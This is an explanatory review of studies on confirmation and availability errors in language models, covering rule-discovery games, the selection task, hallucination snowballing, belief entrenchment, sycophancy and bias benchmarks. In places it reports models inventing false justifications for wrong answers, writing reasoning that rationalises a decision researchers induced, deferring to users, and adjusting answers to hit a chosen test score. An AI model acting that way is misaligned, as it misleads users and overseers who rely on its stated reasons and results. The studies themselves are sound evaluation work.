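A remedy in the prompt has to be supplied every time, so Jhaveri and colleagues also tried to build it into the weights. They collected 72,000 test turns from 1,600 games that a Qwen3 model had played with the Think-in-Opposites prompt, and trained a model to produce the same turns from the plain prompt alone. They evaluated it on games whose rules did not appear in the training data.

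Training Qwen3-32B on its own turns raised its success rate at finding rules from 41% to 64% and its ratio from 0.14 to 0.33. Training Qwen3-8B on the larger model's turns raised its success rate from 21% to 59%. When Qwen3-8B was trained on turns the larger model had produced with the plain prompt, it still reached 44%, but its ratio rose only from 0.15 to 0.22, which could be chance. Here too, a model became much better at finding rules without clearly running a larger share of negative tests.

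Jhaveri and colleagues used the Blicket test, which developmental psychologists designed for children, to check whether the habit carries over to another task. Some of the objects in a room, the "blickets", turn on a machine. The player puts objects on the machine, sees whether it turns on, and has to work out which objects are blickets and what rule the machine follows. In the 192 games, the machine needs at least one blicket, all of them or exactly one. The trained Qwen3-32B solved 77% of the games, compared with 57% before training, and its ratio rose from 0.54 to 0.88. Qwen3-8B trained on its own turns barely improved, from 32% to 34%. The habit did carry over for the larger model, although putting the instruction in the prompt worked better still, at 86%.

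The revised paper of November 2026 adds a test on competition mathematics. The model tries to solve a problem, and if its answer is wrong, it is told so and asked to try again, up to five times. The trained Qwen3-8B eventually solved 60% of the problems from AIME 2025, an American school competition, compared with 33% for the untrained model. On a harder set, Beyond AIME, the figures were 40% and 30%. The larger model's gains, from 73% to 80% and from 52% to 54%, were small enough to be due to chance.

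Jhaveri and colleagues read this as transfer of the same habit, since a model that repeats its first line of reasoning resembles a student who keeps testing the first rule. The results fit that reading poorly. The 8B model improved in mathematics but had shown no reliable gain on the Blicket test, while the 32B model had gained on the Blicket test but did not reliably gain in mathematics. Jhaveri and colleagues suggest that the larger model had less room to improve. But the training also gave both models long practice at continuing a conversation after feedback, which alone might help with a second attempt. The mathematics test lacked the natural comparison, a model trained on the same number of turns from plain-prompt games. The test, AIME 2025, is also small, with only 30 problems.

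### When a positive test is the better choice

In all these ratios, a negative test counts as good practice and a positive test counts as a sign of confirmation error. They are therefore open to Klayman and Ha's objection that positive tests can also expose a wrong guess. Which kind of test works better depends on how the guess relates to the true rule.

Suppose someone picks test cases at random. Let h be the share of all cases that fit the guess, t the share that fit the true rule, and b the share that fit both. A positive test refutes the guess when the case fits the guess but not the rule. A negative test refutes it when the case fits the rule but not the guess. The probabilities are:

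- positive test: (h − b) / h
- negative test: (t − b) / (1 − h)

If 10% of cases fit the rule, 10% fit the guess, and half of those that fit the guess also fit the rule, a positive test, which checks a case that fits the guess, has a probability of 0.05/0.10, or 0.50, of refuting it. For a negative test, which checks a case that doesn't fit the guess, the probability is 0.05/0.90, or about 0.056. The positive test is therefore nine times as likely to expose the mistake. Similarly, someone looking for the cause of a rare disease will usually learn more by examining people who have the suspected cause than by examining people at random from everyone else.

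When h and t are equal, the two numerators are equal, so the positive test is the better choice whenever the guess covers less than half of all cases, however large the overlap is.

In the 2-4-6 task, every triple that fits the guess "up in twos" also fits the rule "increasing", so a positive test can never refute the guess. A random negative test would refute it about one time in six, because about a sixth of all triples are increasing. If the guess is too broad, only a positive test can refute it. For example, if the rule is "consecutive even numbers" and the guess is "up in twos", the triple 1 3 5 fits the guess but breaks the rule.

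Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge the objection but keep Wason's measure because, they say, their rules are generally broad. Some are, such as "at least one odd number", which fits seven triples in eight. But "all cube numbers" fits only about one in 11,000, and "all prime" and "all end in 1" are also very narrow. A starting triple such as −27, 8, 27 can fit both kinds of rule. If the model then guesses "ascending" and the hidden rule is "all cube numbers", the positive test 1 2 3 gets a "no" and refutes the guess at once. But if the model guesses "exactly two odd numbers" and the hidden rule is "at least one odd number", it can run positive tests for all 45 rounds and get "yes" every time.

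The ratio alone is a poor guide to success, as the results for different kinds of rule show. With reasoning and the plain prompt, Qwen3-32B solved 56% of the games about number properties, such as primes and cubes, but only 7% of those about odd and even numbers. Its ratios were similar, at 0.21 and 0.16. Positive tests may have worked better for the number-property rules because those rules are narrower, although a starting triple such as 97, 67, 37 also makes "all prime" easy to guess.

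A low I:C ratio therefore describes how a model tests, but is not enough to establish an error. Starting with positive tests is reasonable when there is no evidence yet on whether the guess is too narrow. Continuing with them becomes less reasonable as the "yes" answers accumulate. In the example where half of the cases that fit the guess also fit the rule, five random positive tests would all get a "yes" only about 3% of the time. After such a run, the guess is probably either right or too narrow, and only a negative test can distinguish the two. A sixth and seventh positive test would then be a confirmation error even by Klayman and Ha's standard. The I:C ratio cannot detect this error because it counts every test equally, however late it comes, and ignores the answers.

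### Games that call for negative tests

Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) designed the games in *FALSIFYBENCH* around this objection. The hidden rule is a broad category, such as "animal", and the starting examples come from a narrower category inside it. A model might see a pocketed bat, a skimmer and a tarsius glis, which are all vertebrates. It will probably start with too narrow a guess, as Wason's students did, and can only find that out by naming something outside the guess, such as an insect. It has 20 turns. Unlike in Jhaveri's games, it decides when to announce an answer, and is told whether the answer is right.

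Twelve models played 100 such games each. GPT-5.2-Chat found the rule in 75% of them and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B in 68%. The best model without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1, found it in 41%. Small models did poorly even with reasoning. GPT-5-Nano, for example, found the rule in only 12% of its games.

Bertolazzi and colleagues report the share of positive tests instead of the I:C ratio. The models without reasoning used positive tests between 66% and 82% of the time, which corresponds to ratios of roughly 0.5 to 0.2, similar to those in Jhaveri's table. But GPT-5.2-Chat used them only 27.3% of the time, a ratio of about 2.7, and GPT-5-Mini and GPT-OSS-20B also ran more negative tests than positive ones. So not all language models favor positive tests. It is uncertain whether the newer models are less prone to this preference or the game discourages it, because the two studies differ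 in both models and tasks.

Models that ran more positive tests found fewer rules, with a rank correlation of −0.78 across the twelve models. The same held for individual games: after allowing for differences between the models, games with ten percentage points more positive tests had odds of success about a third lower. Bertolazzi and colleagues built the games so that positive tests would usually be useless, so negative testing, which they call the primary driver of success, almost has to matter. The correlation shows that models differ in whether they find the strategy these games require, but it is only weak evidence about other kinds of games.

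They also had GPT-5-Mini label how each guess related to the hidden rule, which the I:C ratio doesn't measure. In almost all models, the guess was too narrow on more than half of the turns, as they had intended. On many of the other turns, the guess overlapped the rule only partly or not at all, and positive tests can also refute such guesses. These guesses were more common in games that the models lost. For GPT-5.2-Chat, the share of turns with partly overlapping guesses was 27 percentage points higher in lost games than in won ones.

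Often the model switched from guesses about categories to guesses about spelling, such as "all items start with the letter a". GPT-5.2-Chat made at least one guess about the words themselves in 23 of the 25 games it lost, and GLM-5, a Chinese reasoning model, did so in 41 of its 42 losses. This is partly because lost games last longer, which gives the model more chances to make such a guess. Even so, the strongest models seem to have failed less because they stuck to a favourite guess than because they switched to the wrong kind of guess.

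Models failed in two other ways on the Eleusis benchmark from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Eleusis is a card game from the 1950s in which players work out a secret rule, such as "only red cards", by playing cards and seeing which are accepted. The models played 26 rules three times each and stated a guess and a confidence level on every turn. Most were badly overconfident, and were often right only about 20% of the time when they reported 80% confidence. Some also made their guesses too complicated. When the rule was that ranks repeat in pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 included this in its guess but added conditions about suits and how often each rank could appear.

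Both faults could look like confirmation error, since an overconfident player has little reason to keep testing, and an overcomplicated guess can fit everything seen so far. But Hugging Face recorded the models' guesses without analysing how they chose their cards, so the benchmark does not measure one-sided testing. Its most relevant result is that models scored an average of 25 points on "only spades" and 20 on "no spades". These two rules divide the cards the same way, with "yes" and "no" swapped, so a player that learned equally well from both answers should find them about equally easy. The difference could mean that models learn better from a "yes", or that "only spades" is a more familiar kind of rule.

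### Confirming the rule or copying its words

Wason devised a second famous test, the selection task, in which people check a given rule and don't have to think of one. Four cards each have a number on one side and a letter on the other. The visible sides might be 7, 8, D and d, and the rule is that every card with an odd number has an uppercase letter on its other side. People must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule. The right answer is 7 and d, because only an odd number paired with a lowercase letter would break the rule. Fewer than 10% of people choose these two cards, and a typical choice is 7 and D.

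Wason took this to mean that people were seeking confirmation, since the rule describes an odd number with an uppercase letter. Jonathan Evans and other psychologists later proposed a simpler explanation, matching bias, in which people pick the cards that the rule mentions. The two explanations predict different choices when the rule contains the word "not". If the rule is that a card with an odd number does not have an uppercase letter on its other side, a person seeking confirmation should choose 7 and d. People still tend to choose 7 and D, which is now the correct answer.

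In *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026) gave this test to nine open models. They wrote 160 problems, with "not" in the first half of the rule, the second half, both or neither. Half the problems used arbitrary rules about cards. The other half used duties, such as "if blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves", where the cards to check are the cards showing spilled blood and a nurse without gloves.

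Google's Gemma 3 27B shows the matching pattern most clearly, on the arbitrary rules. The figures are the shares of problems in which it chose each card for the second half of the rule:

| | Card named in the rule | Card not named in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The card is needed to check the rule | 80% | 5% |
| The card is not needed | 70% | 2.5% |

The model's choices depended almost entirely on whether the rule mentioned the card, rather than on whether the card could break the rule. A model that favored confirming cases would have chosen the unneeded cards in both columns, because those cards agree with the second half of the rule.

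The duty rules gave similar results in the models that made enough mistakes to show a pattern. GPT-OSS-20B chose the unneeded card in 52.5% of problems when the rule named it and in 7.5% when it did not. The largest reasoning models made almost no errors on these rules. On the arbitrary rules, the four reasoning models chose unneeded cards slightly more often when the rule did not name them, which is evidence against matching in these models. The rates at which they chose unneeded cards, between 5% and 32.5%, are also too low to suggest a general search for confirmation.

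Abe and colleagues point out that matching amounts to overlooking the word "not", and that transformers have long had trouble with negation. An error that looks like a wish to confirm the rule could therefore come from poor handling of negation. They leave open whether the architecture or the training data is at fault.

People do better with duties than with arbitrary rules, and Leda Cosmides and John Tooby proposed that this is because evolution gave people special abilities for reasoning about social rules. All nine models did better with duties too; Qwen3-32B, for instance, solved 98.8% of the duty problems and 60% of the arbitrary ones. A learner can evidently show this difference without having evolved such an ability itself. The models may have learned it from human writing, or duties may be easier because they make sense, whereas the arbitrary rules pair unrelated things.

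Something like matching might also explain part of the one-sided testing in the number games. A model that has just seen 2 4 6 and proposes 8 10 12 may be copying the look of the example, and a copy will usually fit whatever guess the example suggested. Think-in-Opposites works against copying, which would explain how it could help QwQ without raising the model's ratio. A guess that contains "not" could separate the two explanations as well. If the guess is "the numbers are not all even", a model that picks triples to fit its guess should propose ones with an odd number in them, while a model that copies the words of its guess should propose 2 4 6.

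## Do language models bend evidence towards what they have already said?

In the number games, every test got a plain "yes" or "no", which left little room for interpretation. The second form of confirmation error concerns how a reasoner weighs evidence it already has, and detecting it requires knowing what the reasoner believed beforehand. Psychologists have to ask people what they believe, and answering may commit a person to a view. With many language models, researchers can compute the probability the model gives each possible answer before it writes anything.

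### One false claim leads to another

A language model predicts each word from the text so far, including its own earlier words. In human writing, an explanation that follows "No" usually supports it, so a model that predicts well and has begun its answer with "No" will tend to write a supporting explanation, even when the "No" was a bad guess.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, demonstrated this with ChatGPT and GPT-4. They asked three kinds of question, 500 of each: whether a number is prime, whether a series of flights connects two cities, and whether any senator from a given state had attended a given college. The models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, although the first two kinds take several steps to solve. ChatGPT answered about 40% correctly and GPT-4 about 17%.

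Wrong answers always came with a justification. GPT-4 wrote that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but when asked separately, it said that 13 is not a factor of 9677. When checked this way, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false justifications and GPT-4 rejected 87%. A habit of answering "no" may have inflated these figures, since every number in the prime-number questions was prime, which made "no" the right answer to every check on them. Still, lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain most of the false claims. Asking the models to think step by step removed the errors about senators and greatly reduced the others, presumably because the models no longer had to start with an answer.

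Those two models are out of date, but newer ones can also go wrong because of their own earlier output. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words, each with a number. Each turn named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a record in which they had made a chosen share of the answers wrong. The higher that share, the less accurate the model was on turn 100. This happened even to models with more than 200 billion weights that were almost perfect after an error-free record. Qwen3 models with reasoning enabled were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

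Sinha and colleagues planted the errors, so difficult questions cannot explain this result. The models seem to have continued a record containing errors with more errors. This is not quite a confirmation error, because one wrong total does not support another. Zhang's models, in contrast, made up facts to support a particular claim.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found that false claims in long factual answers clustered more strongly in a bigger model. In the smallest Qwen3 model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one. In a model with 8 billion weights, it was 1.71 times as likely. The paper concludes that bigger models are less reliable, but the bigger model was less likely to make a false claim after either a true or a false one. The share of false claims after a true claim was 74% in the smallest model and 29% in the bigger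 one, which implies that the share after a false claim fell from about 80% to about 50%. Some of the clustering may come from the subject matter, because a model that knows little about one part of a topic will make several mistakes there.

### Reasoning towards the first answer

Models that reason before they answer avoid the problem of a hasty "Yes" or "No", but the reasoning can still follow an initial leaning that the model has not written down. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured this leaning in three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Before any reasoning, they computed the probability p that the model gave to each of the n answer options. The option with the highest probability was the model's leaning, and the entropy of the probabilities showed how strong it was:

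H = − (1 / log n) Σ p log p

H is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when all options are equally likely. With two options, a 90:10 split gives 0.47. The questions came from five sets: everyday knowledge, social situations, physical common sense, yes-or-no questions that combine several facts, and algebra.

On the everyday-knowledge questions, when Mistral-7B initially leaned strongly towards one answer, it wrote shorter reasoning, gave fewer reasons against the other options and was more likely to argue for its original choice. With reasoning, its accuracy on these questions fell from 71.1% to 69.0%, while its accuracy on algebra rose from 21.7% to 34.3%.

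Much of this would also be true of a sensible reasoner. Someone who has good grounds for being 95% sure of an answer should usually reach the same answer after thinking about it, and may not need to think for long. Wan and colleagues' second experiment is more informative. They had one model answer questions using reasoning written by another model. They used only questions where the reasoning was enough to reach an answer, and where that answer differed from the one the answering model already leaned towards. The table shows how often the answering model accepted the answer that the reasoning supported.

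| Questions | Model reading the reasoning | Strong leaning | Medium | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge | OLMo2-7B | 50% | 64% | 78% |
| Everyday knowledge | Mistral-7B | 51% | 72% | 83% |
| Social situations | OLMo2-7B | 42% | 43% | 57% |
| Social situations | Mistral-7B | 38% | 57% | 70% |

The same argument moved a model much less often when the model already leaned strongly the other way. Whether this is an error depends on how often the model was right to resist, which the table doesn't show because it counts agreement with the argument rather than with the truth. A small model wrote the argument, so a confident model also had some reason to distrust it.

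Evidence from inside the network is harder to explain as good judgement. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of reasoning models. It could predict whether a model would use an external tool, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers altered that activity to reverse the decision, the model's behaviour changed in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The written reasoning then often justified the new decision, even though the researchers' intervention had caused it.

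A model cannot bend evidence towards an early answer if it doesn't have one. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), researchers interrupted small Qwen models during arithmetic word problems. After the first step of reasoning, the right answer was available in fewer than 5% of the problems the models could eventually solve. The lack of an early answer may be why reasoning helped Wan's models most with algebra.

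### When a change of mind is predictable

It is hard to distinguish stubbornness from a well-founded opinion in a single case. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) therefore look for a pattern across many cases. They rely on the martingale property of rational belief, which is that a reasoner's later belief should, on average, equal the earlier one.

Suppose a forecaster thinks a bill has a 60% chance of passing and is about to read a committee's report. The report has a 70% chance of being favourable if the bill is going to pass and a 20% chance if it is not, so the overall chance of a favourable report is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50. By Bayes' rule, her estimate should rise to 0.42/0.50, or 84%, after a favourable report and fall to 0.18/0.50, or 36%, after an unfavourable one. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average of her possible new estimates is still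 60%. She knows the report will change her estimate but cannot know in which direction, because if she could expect the report to make her more confident, she should already be more confident before reading it.

Now suppose she gives good news its full weight but lowers her belief only half as far as she should after bad news, to 48%. Her average belief after the report is then 66%. A colleague who starts at 40% and does the reverse, raising their belief only half as far as they should after good news, ends up at 34% on average, so both predictably become surer of what they already thought.

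The Martingale Score, M, is the slope of a line fitted to many such cases:

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant

The two forecasters' beliefs start 0.2 apart and change by +0.06 and −0.06 on average, so M is 0.12/0.2, or 0.6. A rational reasoner would have an M of zero. A positive M indicates entrenchment and a negative M indicates overreaction.

He and colleagues tested six models on forecasting questions, opinions from Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, and whether a conference should accept a paper. GPT-4o read each model's reasoning and rated the belief expressed at each step on a scale from 0 to 1. With ordinary written reasoning, 51 of 54 combinations of model, topic and prompt had a positive score. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for the conference papers and 0.103 for the Reddit opinions. At a score of 0.103, if the starting belief is 30 percentage points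 higher, the expected change in belief in a single step is about 3 points higher.

These effects are small, though they can add up over a long chain of reasoning. Random errors in GPT-4o's ratings are unlikely to have caused them, because if the first rating is too high by chance, the next will tend to be lower, which pushes the score down. A more serious alternative explanation is that the models start cautiously. A model that has good grounds for 90% confidence but opens by presenting both sides will predictably become more confident as it reasons, and also more accurate. In forecasting, however, larger scores went with less accurate predictions. This is evidence against the cautious-start explanation, but it is only a correlation, and He and colleagues did not find it for the conference papers.

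The prompts also had puzzling effects. Telling the models to think critically barely changed the average score, which was 0.072 with the instruction and 0.075 without. All three negative scores came from prompts that told the model to stick to its initial view. The score reflects how beliefs move during written reasoning, but it is probably too crude to show how biased any one model is.

### Keeping one's own answer or agreeing with the user

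Language models also tend to agree with the user, which is called sycophancy. This can look like confirmation error when the user has stated an opinion, because the model may then favour evidence for that opinion, even though it is the user's opinion and not the model's own earlier answer. If the user disputes the model's answer, sycophancy makes the model more likely to change it, while confirmation error makes the model more likely to keep it.

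In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) studied how models hold to their own answers when no user has given an opinion. Google's Gemma 3 12B first chose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second prompt either showed this answer or replaced it with "xx", then asked for a final choice. The model changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. These figures include cases where the prompt also contained advice. Without advice, the model never changed an answer it could see.

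Seeing its earlier answer gave the model no new information about the city, but it made the model more confident. With the answer hidden and no advice, its confidence was almost exactly right. With the answer visible, its confidence was 21 percentage points too high. The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model. Blind copying is also an unlikely explanation, because Gemma corrected a wrong answer 74.5% of the time when the researchers planted it in a very easy question about which of two numbers is even.

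Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, compared a model's own errors with the user's directly. The same mistake appeared either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, which the model then continued. Tsui defined the blind spot as

1 − (success rate after its own error / success rate after the user's error)

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning. At that rate, a model that corrected 80 of 100 errors in the user's message would correct only about 28 of the same errors in its own reply. If agreeing with the user were the main tendency, the models should have left more of the user's errors uncorrected than their own. Adding "Wait" after the model's error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

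Whose error it was may not fully explain the gap. As Tsui acknowledges, moving the error to the user's message also changes its position in the conversation, and the model then starts a new reply instead of continuing an old one. The effect was also much smaller for mistakes that models had made themselves. When Tsui presented these as coming from outside, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

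Measuring agreement with the user requires a further comparison, because another person's opinion can be evidence. *BASIL* (2025) compares a model's answers to the same question when it includes no opinion, a third party's opinion or the user's opinion. If a model gives an answer a probability of 70% with no opinion, 60% when a third party disagrees and 45% when the user disagrees, only the 15-point drop from 60% to 45% is due to the opinion being the user's. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses the same idea with more sources, including experts, and also has the user challenge an answer the model has already given.

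Switching to the user's answer can also be reasonable. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), models did this more often when their original answer was wrong. They may have been less sure of the wrong answers, though they also gave up some correct ones.

### Too much weight on criticism

The advice in Kumaran's experiment supposedly came from another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. If Gemma is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy chooses the other option, Bayes' rule puts Gemma's new confidence at 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%, so it should keep its answer. With its first answer hidden, Gemma lowered its confidence after opposing advice by 2.58 times as much as it should have, on average. In the example, that would take its confidence down to about 37%, and it would switch. Its response to supporting advice was close to correct,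 at 1.095 times the right amount.

Gemma even followed advice that was only 50% accurate, which the prompt described as no better than chance. It changed its answer more often than not unless its initial confidence was above about 77%.

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the models showed no confirmation bias under these conditions. The result counts against a general tendency to favour whatever agrees with the model's belief, which should have made Gemma discount the opposing advice. It doesn't count against the narrower error of treating one's own written answer as evidence that it is correct. When Gemma received opposing advice, it was 30 points underconfident in its first answer if that answer was hidden, but 9 points overconfident if it was visible.

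People often deal with unwelcome evidence by reinterpreting it or finding fault with it. Advice of this kind is also unusual as evidence because the adviser only names an option, which leaves nothing to reinterpret or criticize. By contrast, models in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) judged over three rounds of evidence whether to convict a defendant, and they discounted weak later evidence when it contradicted stronger evidence from earlier rounds. They deviated from Bayes' rule even when the prompt told them to follow it.

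Models may therefore respond differently to someone else's contrary verdict than to a contrary fact about the case. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings has made models too deferential to others, which could hide a confirmation error in any experiment that uses advice. To test this, researchers could give a model the same contrary information once as an adviser's opinion and once as an unattributed fact, then compare how much each changes the model's belief.

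## Do the errors follow the human pattern across tests, model sizes and remedies?

If availability and confirmation errors were stable traits of a language model, a model that makes either error in one test should make it in others, and a remedy that works on one question should work on similar ones. Checking this takes many models and questions. Most large comparisons use vignette tests, which describe a short situation and ask for a judgement or a decision. Simon Malberg and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models from 2024 on 30,000 vignettes covering 30 biases. Alexander Knipper and colleagues, in *The Bias is in the Details*, collected almost 2.9 million answers to questions about eight biases from 45 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025.

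### Measuring a shift or counting biased answers

Malberg and colleagues wrote each test in two versions. All the tests concern management decisions, such as whether a drug company should go ahead with a clinical trial. In the availability test, both versions ask how likely a certain outcome is, and the model picks one of eleven answers from 0% to 100%. Only the second version mentions a recent case in which that outcome occurred. The score is the relative change:

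score = (estimate with the example − estimate without it) / the larger of the two

A model that goes from 30% to 40% scores 0.25, and one that ignores the example scores 0. GPT-4o averaged 0.13. The size of a score is hard to interpret, because a ten-point rise scores 0.11 when it starts at 80% and 1, the maximum, when it starts at 0%.

A positive score is not necessarily an error either. Suppose a manager estimates a 30% chance of delay because three of ten similar projects ran late, and she then hears of an eleventh that also ran late. Four out of eleven is 36%, and the nearest available answer is 40%. She would score 0.25, about twice GPT-4o's average, even though she counted correctly. She should give the new case less weight if someone picked it because it ran late, but she can't tell this from a prompt that only mentions a recent case. A stricter test would fix the true frequency, as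 Tversky and Kahneman did with their lists of names, and vary only how memorable the examples are.

The confirmation test presents a proposal as the model's own, along with arguments against it. In one version the model has not decided on the proposal, and in the other it has. The model states how many of the arguments are relevant. Accepting fewer after the decision counts as bias. GPT-4o's average bias score was 0.00.

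Another test in the same collection comes just as close to confirmation error, although Malberg and colleagues call it conservatism. The prompt contains three reasons to prefer option A, a statement that A is clearly better, and then three reasons to prefer B. A second version swaps the two options, so any real difference in quality cancels out. GPT-4o scored 0.33 in favour of whichever option came first. Some of that preference may be reasonable, since the prompt had declared the first option better. Even so, the two tests lead to different conclusions about whether GPT-4o sticks to an earlier view.

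Knipper and colleagues used no paired versions. Each of their questions has an answer that counts as biased, and the score is the share of responses that avoid it:

resistance = 1 − (biased responses / all responses)

An irrelevant response therefore counts as resistance. In one illustration of confirmation error, someone with a fever and a sore throat thinks it is probably flu, but the doctor says it could be strep throat and it is too early to tell. Asking for flu medication counts as the biased answer. But a model that asks for strep medication may only be deferring to the doctor, and nothing in the description makes strep more likely than flu.

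Their example of availability error is answering "driving" when asked whether flying or driving is safer, after hearing a friend's story about an emergency landing. That flying is safer must be one of the most repeated facts about risk, so a model that followed what its training text mentions most would get this right. Gemma 2 9B, asked about flying after news of a plane crash, replied that flying is statistically among the safest ways to travel.

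### Model size and guessing

By this measure, most models resist both errors. Average resistance was 0.87 to 0.90 for confirmation error, depending on how detailed the prompt was, and 0.72 to 0.87 for availability error. Knipper and colleagues' main result, that models gave biased answers 17.8% to 57.3% of the time, is due more to other biases, such as judging people by stereotypes.

More detailed prompts helped mainly with availability. Resistance was 0.72 with a bare question, 0.82 when the prompt added some context and restated the task, and 0.87 when it also listed steps to work through. Adding true background information made no further difference. The models apparently had the facts they needed and used them more reliably when the task was clearer.

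Small models did much worse, as the seven Qwen2.5 models from the Chinese company Alibaba show:

| Weights (billions) | Resistance to availability error | Resistance to confirmation error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.645 | 0.403 |
| 1.5 | 0.493 | 0.861 |
| 3 | 0.682 | 0.953 |
| 7 | 0.799 | 0.951 |
| 14 | 0.929 | 0.995 |
| 32 | 0.952 | 0.922 |
| 72 | 0.980 | 0.914 |

Resistance to availability error keeps rising with model size above 1.5 billion weights, while resistance to confirmation error peaks at 14 billion and then falls slightly. If the two errors had the same cause, we would expect the columns to look more alike.

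The lowest scores may reflect guessing rather than bias. A model that picked at random would score 0.5 on a question with two options, and several of the smallest models come close to that on both errors. Gemma 3 1B, for example, scored 0.521 on availability and 0.509 on confirmation. In Malberg and colleagues' tests, random answers to the two versions cancel out, so a model that guesses averages about zero and looks unbiased.

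The treatment of guessing matters a lot for Llama 3.2 1B. Its average over all eight biases, 0.453, was the second lowest of the 45 models Knipper and colleagues tested. Malberg and colleagues found it surprisingly unbiased, although it failed to choose any option in 33% of their tests. The different treatment of guessing probably helps explain why Knipper and colleagues found larger models less biased, while Malberg and colleagues found no clear link between bias and either size or general ability.

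Training a model to reason before it answers made little difference to either error, and Knipper and colleagues found no effect on confirmation. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model built on Llama, did worse than the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B on both availability (0.792 against 0.857) and confirmation (0.783 against 0.919), but the 70-billion-weight versions scored almost the same as each other.

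### When the question names the alternative

Llama 3.3 70B chose the biased answer on fewer than 2% of Knipper's confirmation vignettes, a resistance score of 0.983. In the number games of Jhaveri and colleagues, it found only 21% of the hidden rules, and almost three in four of its tests were positive (an I:C ratio of 0.37). QwQ-32B had nearly the same vignette score (0.987) and I:C ratio (0.36), but found 50% of the rules. When scores are this close to the maximum, the vignettes can't be used to distinguish between models.

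The two results are compatible because the vignettes test how a model weighs evidence and the games test how it searches for evidence, and these are only weakly related even in people. The vignettes also remove much of the difficulty by naming the alternative, as when a model is asked to choose between flu and strep. In the number games, the model has to come up with the rival rule itself.

A high vignette score therefore shows that a model can set aside a stated belief when the prompt offers an alternative. That is useful, but a doctor who has settled on the wrong diagnosis often needs help thinking of a disease nobody has mentioned, which is harder.

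### Models that know the tests

High scores could also come from training on text about the tests. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) examined 21 models on four psychological questionnaires and found that models could recall the items, apply the scoring rules and adjust their answers to reach a chosen score.

Vignettes about bias are probably no harder to recognise. Textbooks usually print the tempting answer next to an explanation of why it is wrong, so a model may recognise which bias a question about a vivid accident is meant to test. The scenarios in Knipper's study were new and written by hand, so a model could not recall their exact wording, but it could still recognise a familiar plot. Malberg and colleagues published their test set, and *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) draws on their work for its scenarios. Newer models may have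 seen some of these questions in training.

Researchers can test whether models only repeat published results by comparing a textbook experiment with a version that has the same structure but invented content. If models only repeat what was published, the effect should weaken in the invented version. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports this comparison for several classic effects, and the results varied. For example, one effect grew stronger with new content, and another never appeared. Researchers therefore can't correct for familiarity by subtracting a standard amount from every score. They would have to make the comparison separately for availability and confirmation, which neither Malberg's nor Knipper's group did.

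### Beliefs and preferences

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models 16 classic questions, 100 times each. They tested three models from each of the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families: an older one, a newer large one and a newer small one. All are now well out of date.

Six of the questions concern preferences. In one, a person has received $1,000 and can either take another $500 or gamble on an even chance of another $1,000 or nothing. In its counterpart, the person has received $2,000 and can either give up $500 or gamble on an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Both questions offer a choice between ending up with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, but most people take the certain amount in the first and gamble in the second. The other ten questions concern beliefs and test for errors such as the gambler's fallacy.

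As models advanced, their preferences became more like people's and their beliefs became more accurate. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer most of the time on one of the six preference questions, the small Claude 3 Haiku on three and the large Claude 3 Opus on four. On the ten belief questions, Gemini 1.0 Pro was right most of the time on two, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash on five and Gemini 1.5 Pro on all ten. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were each right most of the time on eight, but Llama 3 70B on only five.

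Availability and confirmation errors are errors of belief, so this pattern suggests they should shrink as models improve. However, familiarity with textbooks could produce both trends. Textbooks give the correct answer to a probability puzzle, but for a choice between gambles they mainly report what most people choose. A model that had learned its textbooks better would therefore solve the puzzles more accurately and choose between gambles more as people do.

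Another experiment by Bini and colleagues used freshly simulated numbers, so its results count against familiarity as the whole explanation. The models saw a chart of 40 values and had to forecast the next ones. Each value kept a fixed share of the previous value's distance from the mean, plus random noise. If the share is 0.4, a value 10 above the mean should be followed, on average, by one 4 above it. People expect too much to carry over, so they give the latest value too much weight, which at least resembles an availability error.

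GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which Bini and colleagues class as the smaller models, made the same mistake. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast the next value almost correctly but also overestimated the carry-over when forecasting five steps ahead. Describing the process to them in more detail, including its formula, made their forecasts of the next value worse, though the same information makes no difference to people.

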